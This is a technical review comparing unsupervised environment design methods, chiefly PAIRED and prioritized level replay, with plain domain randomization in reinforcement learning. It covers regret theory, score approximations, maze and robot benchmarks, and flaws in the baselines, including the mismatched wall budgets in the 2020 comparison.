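# Unsupervised environment design against plain domain randomization: the empirical record

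## Random training levels and levels chosen by regret

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Most of this training happens in simulation, and a simulator can usually produce many variants of an environment, for example by moving the walls of a maze, bending a race track differently or making a slope steeper. The choice of training variants matters because agents trained on a narrow set often fail in environments that differ only slightly from it.

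The simplest way to choose training levels is at random, which is called domain randomization (DR). Since 2020, work on unsupervised environment design (UED) has tried to improve on this by adapting the choice of levels to the agent as it learns. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and its first method. Most UED methods since then have favoured levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve.

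### A maze and its free parameters

Dennis and colleagues used a maze of 15 by 15 tiles. A ring of walls around the edge leaves 169 tiles (13 by 13) for the agent, a goal and some number of additional walls. The agent sees only a 5 by 5 patch of tiles and the direction it is facing. If it reaches the goal at step M out of a maximum of T, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.9·M/T, so a quick success earns close to 1 and a success at the last step earns 0.1. If time runs out, it receives nothing.

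The agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule (in this field, a neural network) that turns what the agent has observed so far into probabilities over its next action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 (0.995 in these mazes), so later rewards count less.

A *level* is one maze with every wall, the start and the goal fixed. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for any fully specified environment, including race tracks. An *underspecified* environment fixes the rules of movement, the reward and the agent's field of view, but leaves the positions of the walls, start and goal open. Its formal name is an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process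 models a task whose state the agent sees only in part, and it consists of actions, observations, states, a transition rule, an observation rule, a reward function and a discount factor. The UPOMDP adds a set Θ of free parameters. Choosing a value θ from Θ (here, a list of positions) produces a level.

A *level generator* is any procedure that outputs such values.

### "Random" depends on the generator

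Dennis and colleagues formally define DR as sampling the free parameters uniformly, regardless of the agent's current policy. This does not specify a single baseline, because the sampling can be uniform over many different things.

In *PACE*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) train on 15 by 15 mazes, each generated by placing 100 walls on uniformly random tiles, with repeats allowed. A second wall on an occupied tile changes nothing, so the finished maze has about 74 walls on average. Each of the 169 free tiles has a probability of (168/169)^100, or about 0.55, of staying empty, so a little under half of them become walls. The standard deviation is only three or four walls, so nearly every maze is about equally crowded, and an agent could train for a hundred million steps without seeing an almost empty one.

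If the generator instead draws the number of walls uniformly between 0 and 100, then places that many on distinct tiles, sparse and dense mazes become equally common. Both procedures produce "random mazes", and a paper could report either as DR, but the training sets are very different. The generator in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) is of the second type. It draws the number of rooms from 1, 2, 4 and 6, then the number of objects uniformly from a range that depends on the number of rooms, and then the type, colour and position of each object.

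The choice of random generator can affect how well the trained agent performs. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) tests this directly in a benchmark on simulated four-legged robots. It describes a terrain by eight parameters, such as slope, stair height and gap width, and trains the same learner on terrains from three random generators, none of which adapts to the agent. The first draws uniformly from the full range, the second draws the same way but shrinks each terrain to a tenth of its distance from flat ground, and the third shrinks each terrain by its own random factor. On the Unitree Go1 robot, with five training runs per method, agents trained on the full range succeeded on 34.9% of a fixed set of moderately easy random terrains, compared with 61.6% for fixed shrinking and 61.2% for random shrinking.

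Two forms of random sampling differed by about 27 percentage points on the same robot with the same number of simulated steps. In the same experiment, a method that selected and replayed high-scoring terrains from the full uniform range reached 45.9%, which was 11 points above the weaker form of random sampling and 16 points below the stronger one.

Part of the gap comes from the test, since the shrunken training terrains are more like the moderately easy test terrains than the full-range training terrains are. But the full range also did worst on structured terrains that no method had trained on, scoring 30.2% against 38.6% for the easy terrains and 42.5% for the mixture. On a different robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, the three generators scored within about two points of each other on the random terrains, so the size of the effect isn't constant.

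Jiang and colleagues similarly found that random mazes with a budget of 50 wall placements already had enough structure for DR to produce highly robust agents. They ran their main comparison with a budget of 25 because at 50 nearly every method eventually solved nearly every test maze.

### Regret

UED needs some criterion for preferring one level to another. Choosing the levels where the agent's return is lowest favors unsolvable ones, such as mazes whose goal is walled off, from which the agent learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues show examples of such mazes built by a generator rewarded for the agent's failures.

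Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with what is possible. Write U_θ(π) for the expected return of policy π on level θ, and π*_θ for the best policy on that level. Then

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi).$$

Regret is 0 on an impossible maze because even the best policy gets no reward. It is also 0 on a maze that the agent already solves as fast as possible. Regret is high only on levels where the agent does much worse than some other policy would.

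A *minimax regret* policy is one whose largest regret, over all levels, is as small as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{MMR}} \in \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi).$$

Dennis and colleagues trace the idea of minimizing worst-case regret to Leonard Savage's work on decisions under ignorance, where the decision-maker has no probabilities. In the same vocabulary, DR corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason (treat all cases as equally likely and maximize the average), and training on the levels with the lowest return corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule. DR therefore seeks a high average return under the generator's distribution, while regret-based UED seeks a low worst-case regret.

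### The guarantee at equilibrium

The theory treats training as a game between the agent and a level chooser whose payoff is the agent's regret. The chooser may mix levels, so its strategy is a probability distribution Λ over them. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (π, Λ) in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The argument from equilibrium to robustness is short:

1. On any fixed level the best achievable return is a constant, so an agent that raises its return lowers its regret by the same amount. What one side gains the other loses.
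2. At equilibrium the chooser cannot gain by switching, so Λ puts weight only on levels where π's regret is at its maximum. The average regret of π under Λ equals its largest regret anywhere.
3. The agent cannot gain by switching either, so every other policy π′ has at least as much average regret under Λ.
4. An average never exceeds a maximum, so π′ has at least that much regret on some level.

In symbols,

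$$\max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}[\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}[\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')] \le \max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi').$$

No policy has a lower worst-case regret than π, and π's regret on every level is at most that value. UED papers call this the "robustness guarantee". Dennis and colleagues prove a version of it for their method PAIRED, in which a second agent stands in for the unknown best policy.

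They also prove that if every outcome is clearly a success or clearly a failure, and some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then a minimax regret policy does too. "Clearly" means that returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the classes. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise meets this condition. The speed-dependent maze reward above, taken literally, does not, because successes range from 0.1 to nearly 1 while the gap between the slowest success and a failure is only 0.1. With that reward, an agent could in principle give up certain success on every maze to be faster on most of them and still have minimal worst-case regret.

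### What the guarantee leaves open

The argument does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Dennis and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both acknowledge. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) consider convergence unlikely in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. The original proof treats the game as a payoff table over a finite list of deterministic policies, but actual training adjusts the weights of neural networks on both sides. This makes the agent's objective non-convex and the generator's non-concave, and optimization theory has no general convergence result for that case. Their method replaces the generator with a probability distribution over a stored set of levels, plus a bonus for keeping the distribution spread out. They prove that this version converges to a local form of equilibrium, though their experiments drop some of the proof's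 assumptions because performance was better without them.

Even at equilibrium, the bound can be too loose to be very useful. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example with two kinds of level. In the first, a T-shaped maze, the goal is in the left or the right arm, and the agent cannot see which. The arm with the goal gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1. Any guess averages 0 over the two versions, while the best policy for each version gets 1, so an average regret of 1 is unavoidable. The other levels are ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret on them never exceeds 0.9.

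A regret-maximizing chooser in this world ends up alternating forever between the two T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and never shows it an ordinary maze. An agent that fails every ordinary maze has a regret of 0.9 on them, which is below 1, so its policy still counts as a minimax regret policy. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It occurs only when there is regret that no policy can remove, which happens when levels look alike to the agent but require different behaviour. When one policy can be optimal on all levels, the minimax regret is zero and the problem does not arise.

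Minimax regret also guarantees nothing about the average score, as a table in the appendix to Dennis and colleagues' paper shows. In its example, a cautious policy scores 75 on each of five levels. Five other policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, and each fails on a different level. The cautious policy's regret is never above 25, while each of the others has a regret of 100 on the level it fails, so minimax regret selects the cautious one, even though it averages 75 and the others average 80. If 75 counts as success and 0 as failure, the cautious policy looks like the right choice, which is what the example was built to show. But an evaluation that reports mean score over randomly drawn levels would rank it last. Jiang and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which the minimax regret policy earns nothing on all but two levels.

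If training worked perfectly, an agent trained by DR should do better on average over its own training distribution, because DR optimizes that average, and an agent trained on regret should do better in the worst cases. When a UED method also does better on average, its guarantee can't explain the result. The most plausible explanations are that its levels made learning faster or that DR had not finished learning when the training budget ran out.

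### Three scores in place of regret

The best achievable return on a level is usually unknown, and finding it would require training an agent to perfection on that level alone. Practical methods therefore use scores computed from the agent's own episodes. Most comparisons between UED and DR use one of three such scores.

Two of them rely on the agent's value function V, a network trained alongside the policy to predict the return still to come. The basic ingredient is the one-step prediction error δ_t = r_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t), where r_t is the reward and o_t the observation at step t. It is positive when things went better than predicted. A weighted sum of the errors from step t onward, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step, is the standard estimate of the agent's *advantage* at that step. Positive value loss (PVL) averages the positive part of this estimate, written Â_t, over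 an episode of length T:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad \text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max(\hat{A}_t,\ 0).$$

As Jiang and colleagues point out when they introduce it, PVL is a heavily biased estimate of regret, because it measures surprise relative to the current policy, which may be far from the best. Their alternative, Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), puts in the highest return that the agent has ever obtained on the level:

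$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\right).$$

In tasks with frequent rewards they subtract only the prediction at the start of the episode.

The last score does without a value function. If p is the agent's success rate on a level, its learnability is

$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p),$$

which peaks at 0.25 for levels solved half the time and falls to 0 at both ends. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, brought this score into UED from earlier work on curricula. Their main justification reads the formula as a product: p is the chance that an episode contains a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. It is also the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. Monette and colleagues use that reading to extend the score to tasks with graded returns.

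In three example mazes, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. It never solves maze A, solves maze B half the time and always solves maze C, so their learnability is 0, 0.25 and 0. True regret is 0.5 for B and 0 for C. For A, it is 1, the highest of the three, if the goal can be reached, and 0 if a wall seals the goal off.

The table adds columns for PVL and MaxMC, assuming λ = 1, a prediction that stays constant through the episode, and PVL averaged over many episodes. In the "exact" columns, the value function predicts the agent's actual success rate on each maze. In the "shared" columns, the agent cannot tell B from C, so it predicts their mean success rate, 0.75, on both.

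| Maze | Success rate | True regret | Learnability | PVL, exact | MaxMC, exact | PVL, shared | MaxMC, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, goal reachable | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

None of the computable scores separates the two versions of A. An agent that has never reached a goal has no evidence that the goal is reachable, so all of these methods can miss the levels with the greatest true regret. Whether that matters is debatable. In a maze that pays only at the goal, an agent that never gets there receives no reward to learn from, and Monette and colleagues note that levels with high regret may not help learning at all. On that view, it is right to select levels by learnability, which leaves A out until training on easier mazes has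 brought it within reach. But the equilibrium argument then no longer applies, because it needs a zero-sum game, and an agent that raises its return on a level doesn't reliably lower the level's learnability (going from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 raises it).

PVL and MaxMC also depend heavily on the value function. With exact predictions, PVL matches learnability in this toy case, and MaxMC equals true regret on any maze the agent has solved at least once. But with the shared prediction, MaxMC gives B and C the same score, and PVL is twice as high for the mastered maze as for the half-solved one. An agent that sees a 5 by 5 patch of a maze will often be in roughly this position.

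### How the comparisons measure success

The *solve rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. *Zero-shot transfer* is performance, without further learning, on levels that were never part of training. These levels are often hand-designed mazes or tracks, and the score is the solve rate or the mean return.

CVaR (conditional value at risk) evaluation looks at the worst cases instead. In the procedure of Rutherford and colleagues, the evaluator draws 10,000 random levels, restricted to solvable ones, runs the agent for 10 episodes on each, and finds the α% of levels where it did worst. The agent then plays those levels again, and the success rate in this second round is the result. Without the replay, the result would be too low, because some levels are picked only because the agent had bad luck on them. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate the size of this error for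 2,000 levels that all have a true success rate of 0.5. With four episodes per level, the worst quarter appears to have a success rate of 0.19.

The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, usually pooled over training runs and test tasks, and averages the rest, so a single collapsed run cannot drag the average down. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, 2021) recommended reporting such figures with confidence intervals from resampling the runs, and warned that these intervals are too narrow with only three runs.

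### The question

With equal training, does choosing levels produce a better agent than drawing them at random?

An equal training budget can mean equal simulated steps or equal updates to the agent, and two methods can match on one and differ on the other. For example, a method that plays a level to score it, without learning from the episode, uses simulated steps that domain randomization (DR) would have used for learning.

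Random and regret-based level selection also overlap. Most of the methods that have competed with DR filter levels from a random generator. According to Monette and colleagues, these methods tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unfiltered random levels. Comparing them with DR therefore measures what the filter adds to a particular generator, and the filter can add less when the generator already produces useful levels.

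## PAIRED and the first maze results, 2020

The comparison between UED and DR began when Dennis and colleagues argued that an agent trained on random mazes will fail in a structured one. When every wall tile lands on a random square, long walls, corridors and closed rooms almost never appear. They also objected that the difficulty of random mazes stays fixed while the agent improves. Their remedy, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), replaces the random generator with a neural network that learns to build mazes.

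### How PAIRED works

PAIRED trains three networks at once. The *protagonist* is the agent the experimenter wants to end up with. The *antagonist* is a second agent that stands in for the best policy. The *generator* builds the mazes.

1. The generator starts from an empty grid. Its first move places the agent, its second places the goal, and each of the next 50 places a wall on one of the 169 free tiles. Some of these can land on occupied tiles, so the finished maze may have fewer than 50 walls.
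2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished maze several times.
3. The antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return gives the estimated regret.
4. The generator receives this number as its reward for the whole sequence of 52 moves, and its learning algorithm makes the moves that led to large gaps more likely.
5. Both players update too. In the basic algorithm, the antagonist's reward is the gap and the protagonist's is minus the gap. Dennis and colleagues also tried giving both players the ordinary maze reward, which led them to solve more complex mazes during training, but the agents in the transfer tests below learned from the gap.

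The maze reward is larger for faster solutions, which pushes the generator toward easy mazes that the protagonist still fails. Suppose the protagonist fails two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 10 steps and the other in 100. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist gets 0.96 on the first maze and 0.64 on the second, so the generator gets more reward for the first. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the gap between the two agents' rewards closes and the generator has to find a harder one. This is supposed to produce a curriculum without anyone designing it.

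The estimate in step 3 doesn't only measure a difference in skill. Take two equally good players who each solve a maze with probability p, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two attempts by the antagonist. The antagonist's best result is a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and the protagonist's average is p, so the expected gap is

$$1-(1-p)^2-p = p(1-p).$$

Under the learnability score, the generator receives some reward for mazes that both players solve about half the time, even when the players are equally able.

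### The minimax adversary

A simpler design drops the antagonist and rewards the generator when the protagonist fails. Dennis and colleagues used this design as a baseline and called it the minimax adversary. Its generator drifts toward mazes with a sealed-off goal, where it can't increase its reward further because no agent can score above 0. PAIRED's generator gets no reward for such a maze because the protagonist and antagonist both fail.

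The same thing happened outside mazes, in an experiment with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary applied torques to the robot's joints, at first under a limit on its strength. Once the limit was removed, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable. That experiment has no DR baseline, so the paper's evidence against DR comes only from the mazes.

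### The 2020 experiment

The baselines were the minimax adversary and domain randomization (DR), which placed the agent, goal and blocks uniformly at random. All agents had a recurrent network, which gave them some memory of what they had seen, and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Jiang and colleagues give the PAIRED agents' training budget as 3 billion steps.

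During training, Dennis and colleagues tracked the length of the shortest route through the mazes each agent solved. For PAIRED this rose over time, to about 15 steps in the best setup, while for DR and the minimax adversary it stayed low. This is weak evidence about the agents' abilities because each agent was measured on mazes generated by its own method. If DR rarely generates longer mazes, its agent has little chance to show that it could solve them.

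The transfer tests used the same six mazes for every method. Each result rests on five training runs with 10 attempts per run.

- Two mazes differed from the training mazes only in the number of blocks, and one of these had 50. All methods did well, though the minimax adversary's agents were significantly worse with 50 blocks.
- Four Rooms has a simple layout that random sampling is unlikely to produce. Nearly straight paths usually lead to the goal.
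- 16 Rooms requires a much longer route. PAIRED had a large advantage here.
- Labyrinth is a spiral. PAIRED agents solved it in 40% of attempts, minimax agents in 10% and DR agents in none.
- Maze has branching corridors and dead ends, so the agent has to backtrack. PAIRED agents solved it in 18% of attempts, and DR and minimax agents in none.

Dennis and colleagues give exact rates only for Labyrinth and Maze, and show the rest as bars with 95% confidence intervals.

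PAIRED solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%, while DR solved neither. With 50 attempts, 18% is nine successes. If all 50 were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 10% to 31%, but the 10 attempts in each run share one trained agent, so the real uncertainty is larger. One agent that solved Maze nine times out of 10 and four that never solved it would also produce 18%. The zeros for DR are uncertain too. If 40% of DR training runs produced an agent able to solve Labyrinth, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of five runs did.

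PAIRED also had more settings to tune than DR. The search covered the size of the generator's network, whether it had memory, how strongly training encouraged varied moves, and whether the players learned from regret. Most of these options did not exist for DR, which has no generator network. The final choice came from tests on validation mazes, which included another labyrinth and another maze.

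### The DR baseline had half as many walls

The most serious problem emerged a year later. In a paper with Dennis as joint first author, Jiang and colleagues note that the 2020 DR baseline had a budget of 25 blocks, while the PAIRED generator had 50.

The number of blocks matters a great deal for a claim about structure, because any particular straight wall of six tiles is about 90 times as likely to appear when 50 blocks fall on distinct random tiles as when 25 do. The 2020 experiment compared an adaptive generator with up to 50 blocks to a random one with 25, so its results don't establish how much of PAIRED's lead came from adapting to the agent.

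When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 50 blocks, DR did better than PAIRED. After 500 million steps, DR agents solved most of the test mazes almost every time, including Labyrinth, on which DR had scored 0% in 2020. The exceptions were Maze and PerfectMaze, a family of randomly generated mazes. The agents saw a 7 by 7 patch instead of 5 by 5, which may have helped, but they trained for only a sixth as many steps as the original PAIRED agents.

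Their main comparison uses 25 blocks, which should favour a generator that can place its few walls deliberately. The table shows results with standard errors after 250 million steps, with 10 training runs per method and 100 attempts per maze.

| Test maze | DR | Minimax adversary | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Labyrinth2 (rotated) | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
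| LargeCorridor | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Maze | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Maze2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| SixteenRooms | 0.9 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Mean | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.0 |

These figures are almost certainly solve rates, although the original table labels them mean returns. Some of the other methods score 1.0 on SixteenRooms, and a return that high would require crossing the maze in about a dozen steps.

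PAIRED did at most slightly better than DR on Labyrinth and Maze2, well within the errors, and clearly worse on four of the other mazes. Adding a replay buffer to PAIRED raised its mean to 0.4, level with DR. PAIRED also took about 160 hours to run 250 million steps, compared with 40 for DR. The gap is much smaller in *JaxUED* (2024), a library of fast UED implementations, where a PAIRED run takes 1.7 hours and a DR run 1.5.

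The 25-block rerun is also limited, because it trained for only 250 million steps, a twelfth of the original budget, and PAIRED's mazes grow complex slowly. It shows that PAIRED is worse than DR early in training, but not whether PAIRED would have caught up by 3 billion steps. The 50-block result is harder to dismiss, since DR was close to the ceiling on most mazes after 500 million steps.

### Why the generator struggled

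The explanations mostly concern the generator's learning problem. It makes 52 moves and then receives a single reward, which doesn't show which of the 50 walls mattered. This is a hard case of credit assignment, the problem of working out which action produced a reward. Both players also keep learning, so a maze that produced a large gap earlier in training may produce none now. Jiang and colleagues saw a mild oscillation in the training curves, with the generator's reward falling as the protagonist adapted and rising again when the generator found new layouts to exploit.

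Dennis and colleagues had also tried a generator that chose, tile by tile, whether to place a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing. It reached a solved path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the version they adopted. They suspected that an untrained generator of this type makes mostly impossible mazes, so neither player ever succeeds and there is no gap between their scores to learn from.

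In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) identified a further failure that they call entropy collapse, in which the generator settles early on a narrow set of designs and stops exploring. In their 25-block runs, the number of walls dropped sharply during training, and the generator often produced empty mazes, from which an agent learns little about navigation.

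The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied choices. The 2021 rerun may have put PAIRED at a disadvantage on this point. The generator behind the 2020 transfer results had an entropy coefficient of 0.1, but Jiang and colleagues searched only up to 0.01 and settled on 0.

### Attempts to stabilize PAIRED

Mediratta and colleagues tried three changes to PAIRED. They added an entropy bonus for the generator and both players. They trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, to keep it from falling too far behind. They also replaced the learned generator with random edits to stored levels, scoring levels by the gap in performance between the two players.

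With 25 blocks, plain PAIRED had a mean solve rate of 0.24 across five training runs and 12 test mazes. Adding the entropy bonus alone raised the rate to 0.45, while adding imitation alone lowered it to 0.18. Adding both raised it to 0.59, close to the 0.64 of robust PLR, a method that replays selected random mazes.

The paper's maze experiments include no DR baseline (its only direct comparison with DR is on race tracks), so judging whether this put PAIRED ahead of DR requires combining results from two papers. Six test mazes have the same names in the 25-block tables of Mediratta and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues. Two methods appear in both tables, and each method's average over these six mazes is roughly the same in both, which suggests that the setups are similar enough for a rough comparison.

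| Method | Mean over six mazes, 2021 | Mean over six mazes, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| PAIRED | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| DR | 0.33 | not run |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and imitation | not run | 0.57 |

On these figures, stabilized PAIRED beats DR by a wide margin in sparse mazes. Three of the six mazes were also used for tuning, but PAIRED still leads by 0.53 to 0.30 on the other three. The main reservation is that both the players and the generator received an entropy bonus, which might also have helped DR. The figures also don't cover the 50-block case, where DR had the advantage.

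In a further experiment, the number of wall placements varied from 0 to 60. The entropy bonus raised PAIRED's mean from 0.21 to 0.52, against 0.61 for ACCEL, which makes small edits to high-scoring levels. The only variant to match ACCEL combined imitation with random edits and had no learned generator. It scored 0.79 against ACCEL's 0.75 over 10 runs. Each table gives an error of 0.03, but ACCEL's score differs by 0.14 between the two tables for the same training setup, so differences of 0.1 between methods in these mazes may not be reliable.

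Other work with learned generators has not reproduced the large lead over DR reported in 2020. *Diversity Induced Environment Design via Self-Play* (2023) describes DR as a strong baseline on 25-block mazes, and its own learned generator reaches a similar mean return. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), PAIRED performs about as well as DR in standard mazes. The same paper tests generators that, like PAIRED's, finish the level before the student starts to play. They do worse than DR, even when the agent's starting position is random.

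That paper also shows a limit that better training of the generator would not remove. In a version of the maze with keys, some hand-designed test levels can only be solved with a key. A PAIRED generator gets a high reward only where the antagonist succeeds, so it gets nothing for mazes that require keys while the antagonist can't use them. The generator is therefore unlikely to build such mazes, and the student doesn't encounter them in training and does extremely poorly on the test levels that need a key.

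## Replaying selected random mazes, 2021

PAIRED's generator struggled to learn to build useful mazes from a single reward per maze. A random generator needs no training, and if it draws enough mazes, some will have long routes and dead ends by chance. The agent's episodes can then show which mazes are worth keeping. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a method that works this way, PLR, and Jiang and colleagues applied it to UED a year later.

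PLR only requires the simulator to generate levels and reproduce a given one on request, for example from its random seed. PLR never edits a level or uses information about its layout. Without replay, it is the same as DR, so comparing the two tests only the filter.

### How PLR chooses a level

1. Before each episode, a random draw determines whether the agent plays a new level or a stored one. In the maze experiments each had a probability of one half.
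2. For a new level, the random generator draws a maze and the agent plays it.
3. PLR computes a score from the episode. In the mazes this was MaxMC, the gap between the best return so far on the level and the agent's predicted return.
4. The level goes into a buffer with room for 4,000. If the buffer is full, PLR finds the stored level with the lowest probability of replay and replaces it, provided the new level has a higher score.
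5. For a replay, PLR draws a stored level, the agent plays it again, and PLR updates its score and the time of its last visit.
6. In the original version, the agent learns from new and replayed levels alike.

The draw in step 5 favours levels that have high scores or that the agent has not visited for a long time. Let rank_i be level i's position when the scores are in descending order, c the number of episodes so far, and C_i the episode in which the agent last played the level. The probability of replaying level i is

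$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}.$$

A low temperature β concentrates the first term on the highest-ranked levels. The staleness coefficient ρ sets the weight on time since the last visit. PLR needs this second term because a level's score reflects the agent when it last played that level, and the agent has changed since. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this scheme.

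Here is an example with four stored mazes at episode 100, with β and ρ both at 0.3, as in the maze experiments.

| Maze | Score | Last played | Share by rank | Share by staleness | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 98 | 0.881 | 0.02 | 0.623 |
| B | 0.39 | 90 | 0.087 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| C | 0.10 | 60 | 0.023 | 0.40 | 0.136 |
| D | 0.02 | 52 | 0.009 | 0.48 | 0.150 |

A and B have almost the same score, but A's share by rank is ten times as large because rank depends only on the order of the scores. D is more likely to be replayed than B because it has gone longer without being replayed. B also has the lowest replay probability, so a new maze would have to displace it. A new maze scoring 0.20 would therefore not be added, even though it scores higher than C and D.

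With these settings, the top-ranked maze in a full buffer of 4,000 gets about 87% of the replay probability assigned by rank, and so about 61% of all replays at that moment. It doesn't usually stay on top for long, because a maze's MaxMC score falls towards zero once the agent solves it reliably and predicts that it will.

### First results on Procgen

PLR was first tested on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel trained agents on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps, drawing the levels either uniformly or by PLR, and tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. Over 10 runs, PLR's test returns were 28% higher on average, with significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. Much of this average gain came from one game, BigFish, where the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9. The median gain was about 9%, and returns on Procgen's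 own maze game did not improve. The settings were tuned on test returns, which biases the comparison in PLR's favor, but the same settings then gave a 35% gain on a harder version of the games.

These results set high expectations, but the problem differed from the one in UED. An agent that trains on only 200 levels can learn to recognize them individually. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) argues that PLR reduces this overfitting by giving less weight to levels where the agent's predictions are already accurate. DR in mazes doesn't have this weakness, because the agent gets a new random maze every episode and has little to memorize.

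An appendix to *Prioritized Level Replay* compares PLR with uniform sampling in a setting closer to UED, where both methods have an unlimited supply of levels. It uses two grid-world tasks, one with connected rooms and the other with locked doors and hidden keys. PLR still did better than uniform sampling, except with the smallest buffer in the second task, but each result comes from only three runs.

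### Learning only from replayed levels

Jiang and colleagues changed step 6. In their version, robust PLR, the agent still plays new random mazes, but only to score them, and the learning algorithm updates the agent only on replayed mazes. With a replay probability of one half, the agent does not train on about half of its experience. In *JaxUED*, replay by default starts only when the buffer is half full, so with 4,000 places a robust PLR agent would play its first 2,000 or so mazes without learning anything.

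The argument for discarding data comes from the minimax regret guarantee. Plain PLR has two sources of levels, a curator that replays high-regret levels with probability p and a random generator that supplies the rest. The agent maximizes its average return over this mixture. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the system reaches equilibrium and all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then

$$\max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) \le R^* + 2(B^+-B^-)(1-p),$$

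where R* is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. Maze returns lie between 0 and 1, so with p at 0.5 the last term equals 1. No regret can exceed 1 anyway, which means that the bound is empty for plain PLR at the replay rate used in the mazes. At p = 0.95 the term would be 0.1. If the agent learns only from replayed levels, p is effectively 1 as far as learning is concerned, the term disappears, and the agent has minimal worst-case regret at equilibrium.

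The proof includes an example of how random levels can pull an agent away from that policy. With numbers filled in, the example has two hard levels and 98 plain ones. Two specialist policies each earn 1 on one hard level and nothing anywhere else. Two compromise policies each earn 0.6 on one hard level, nothing on the other, and 0.3 on every plain level. The agent may alternate evenly between the two specialists or the two compromises. The curator replays the hard levels, where regret is highest.

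| | Mean return, hard levels | Mean return, all 100 levels | Mean return, half of each | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.5 |
| Compromises | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.7 |

An agent that learns from an equal mixture of replayed and random levels chooses the compromises. An agent that learns only from the replayed hard levels chooses the specialists, which have lower worst-case regret, but it loses almost all of its average return. "Robust" here therefore refers only to minimax regret.

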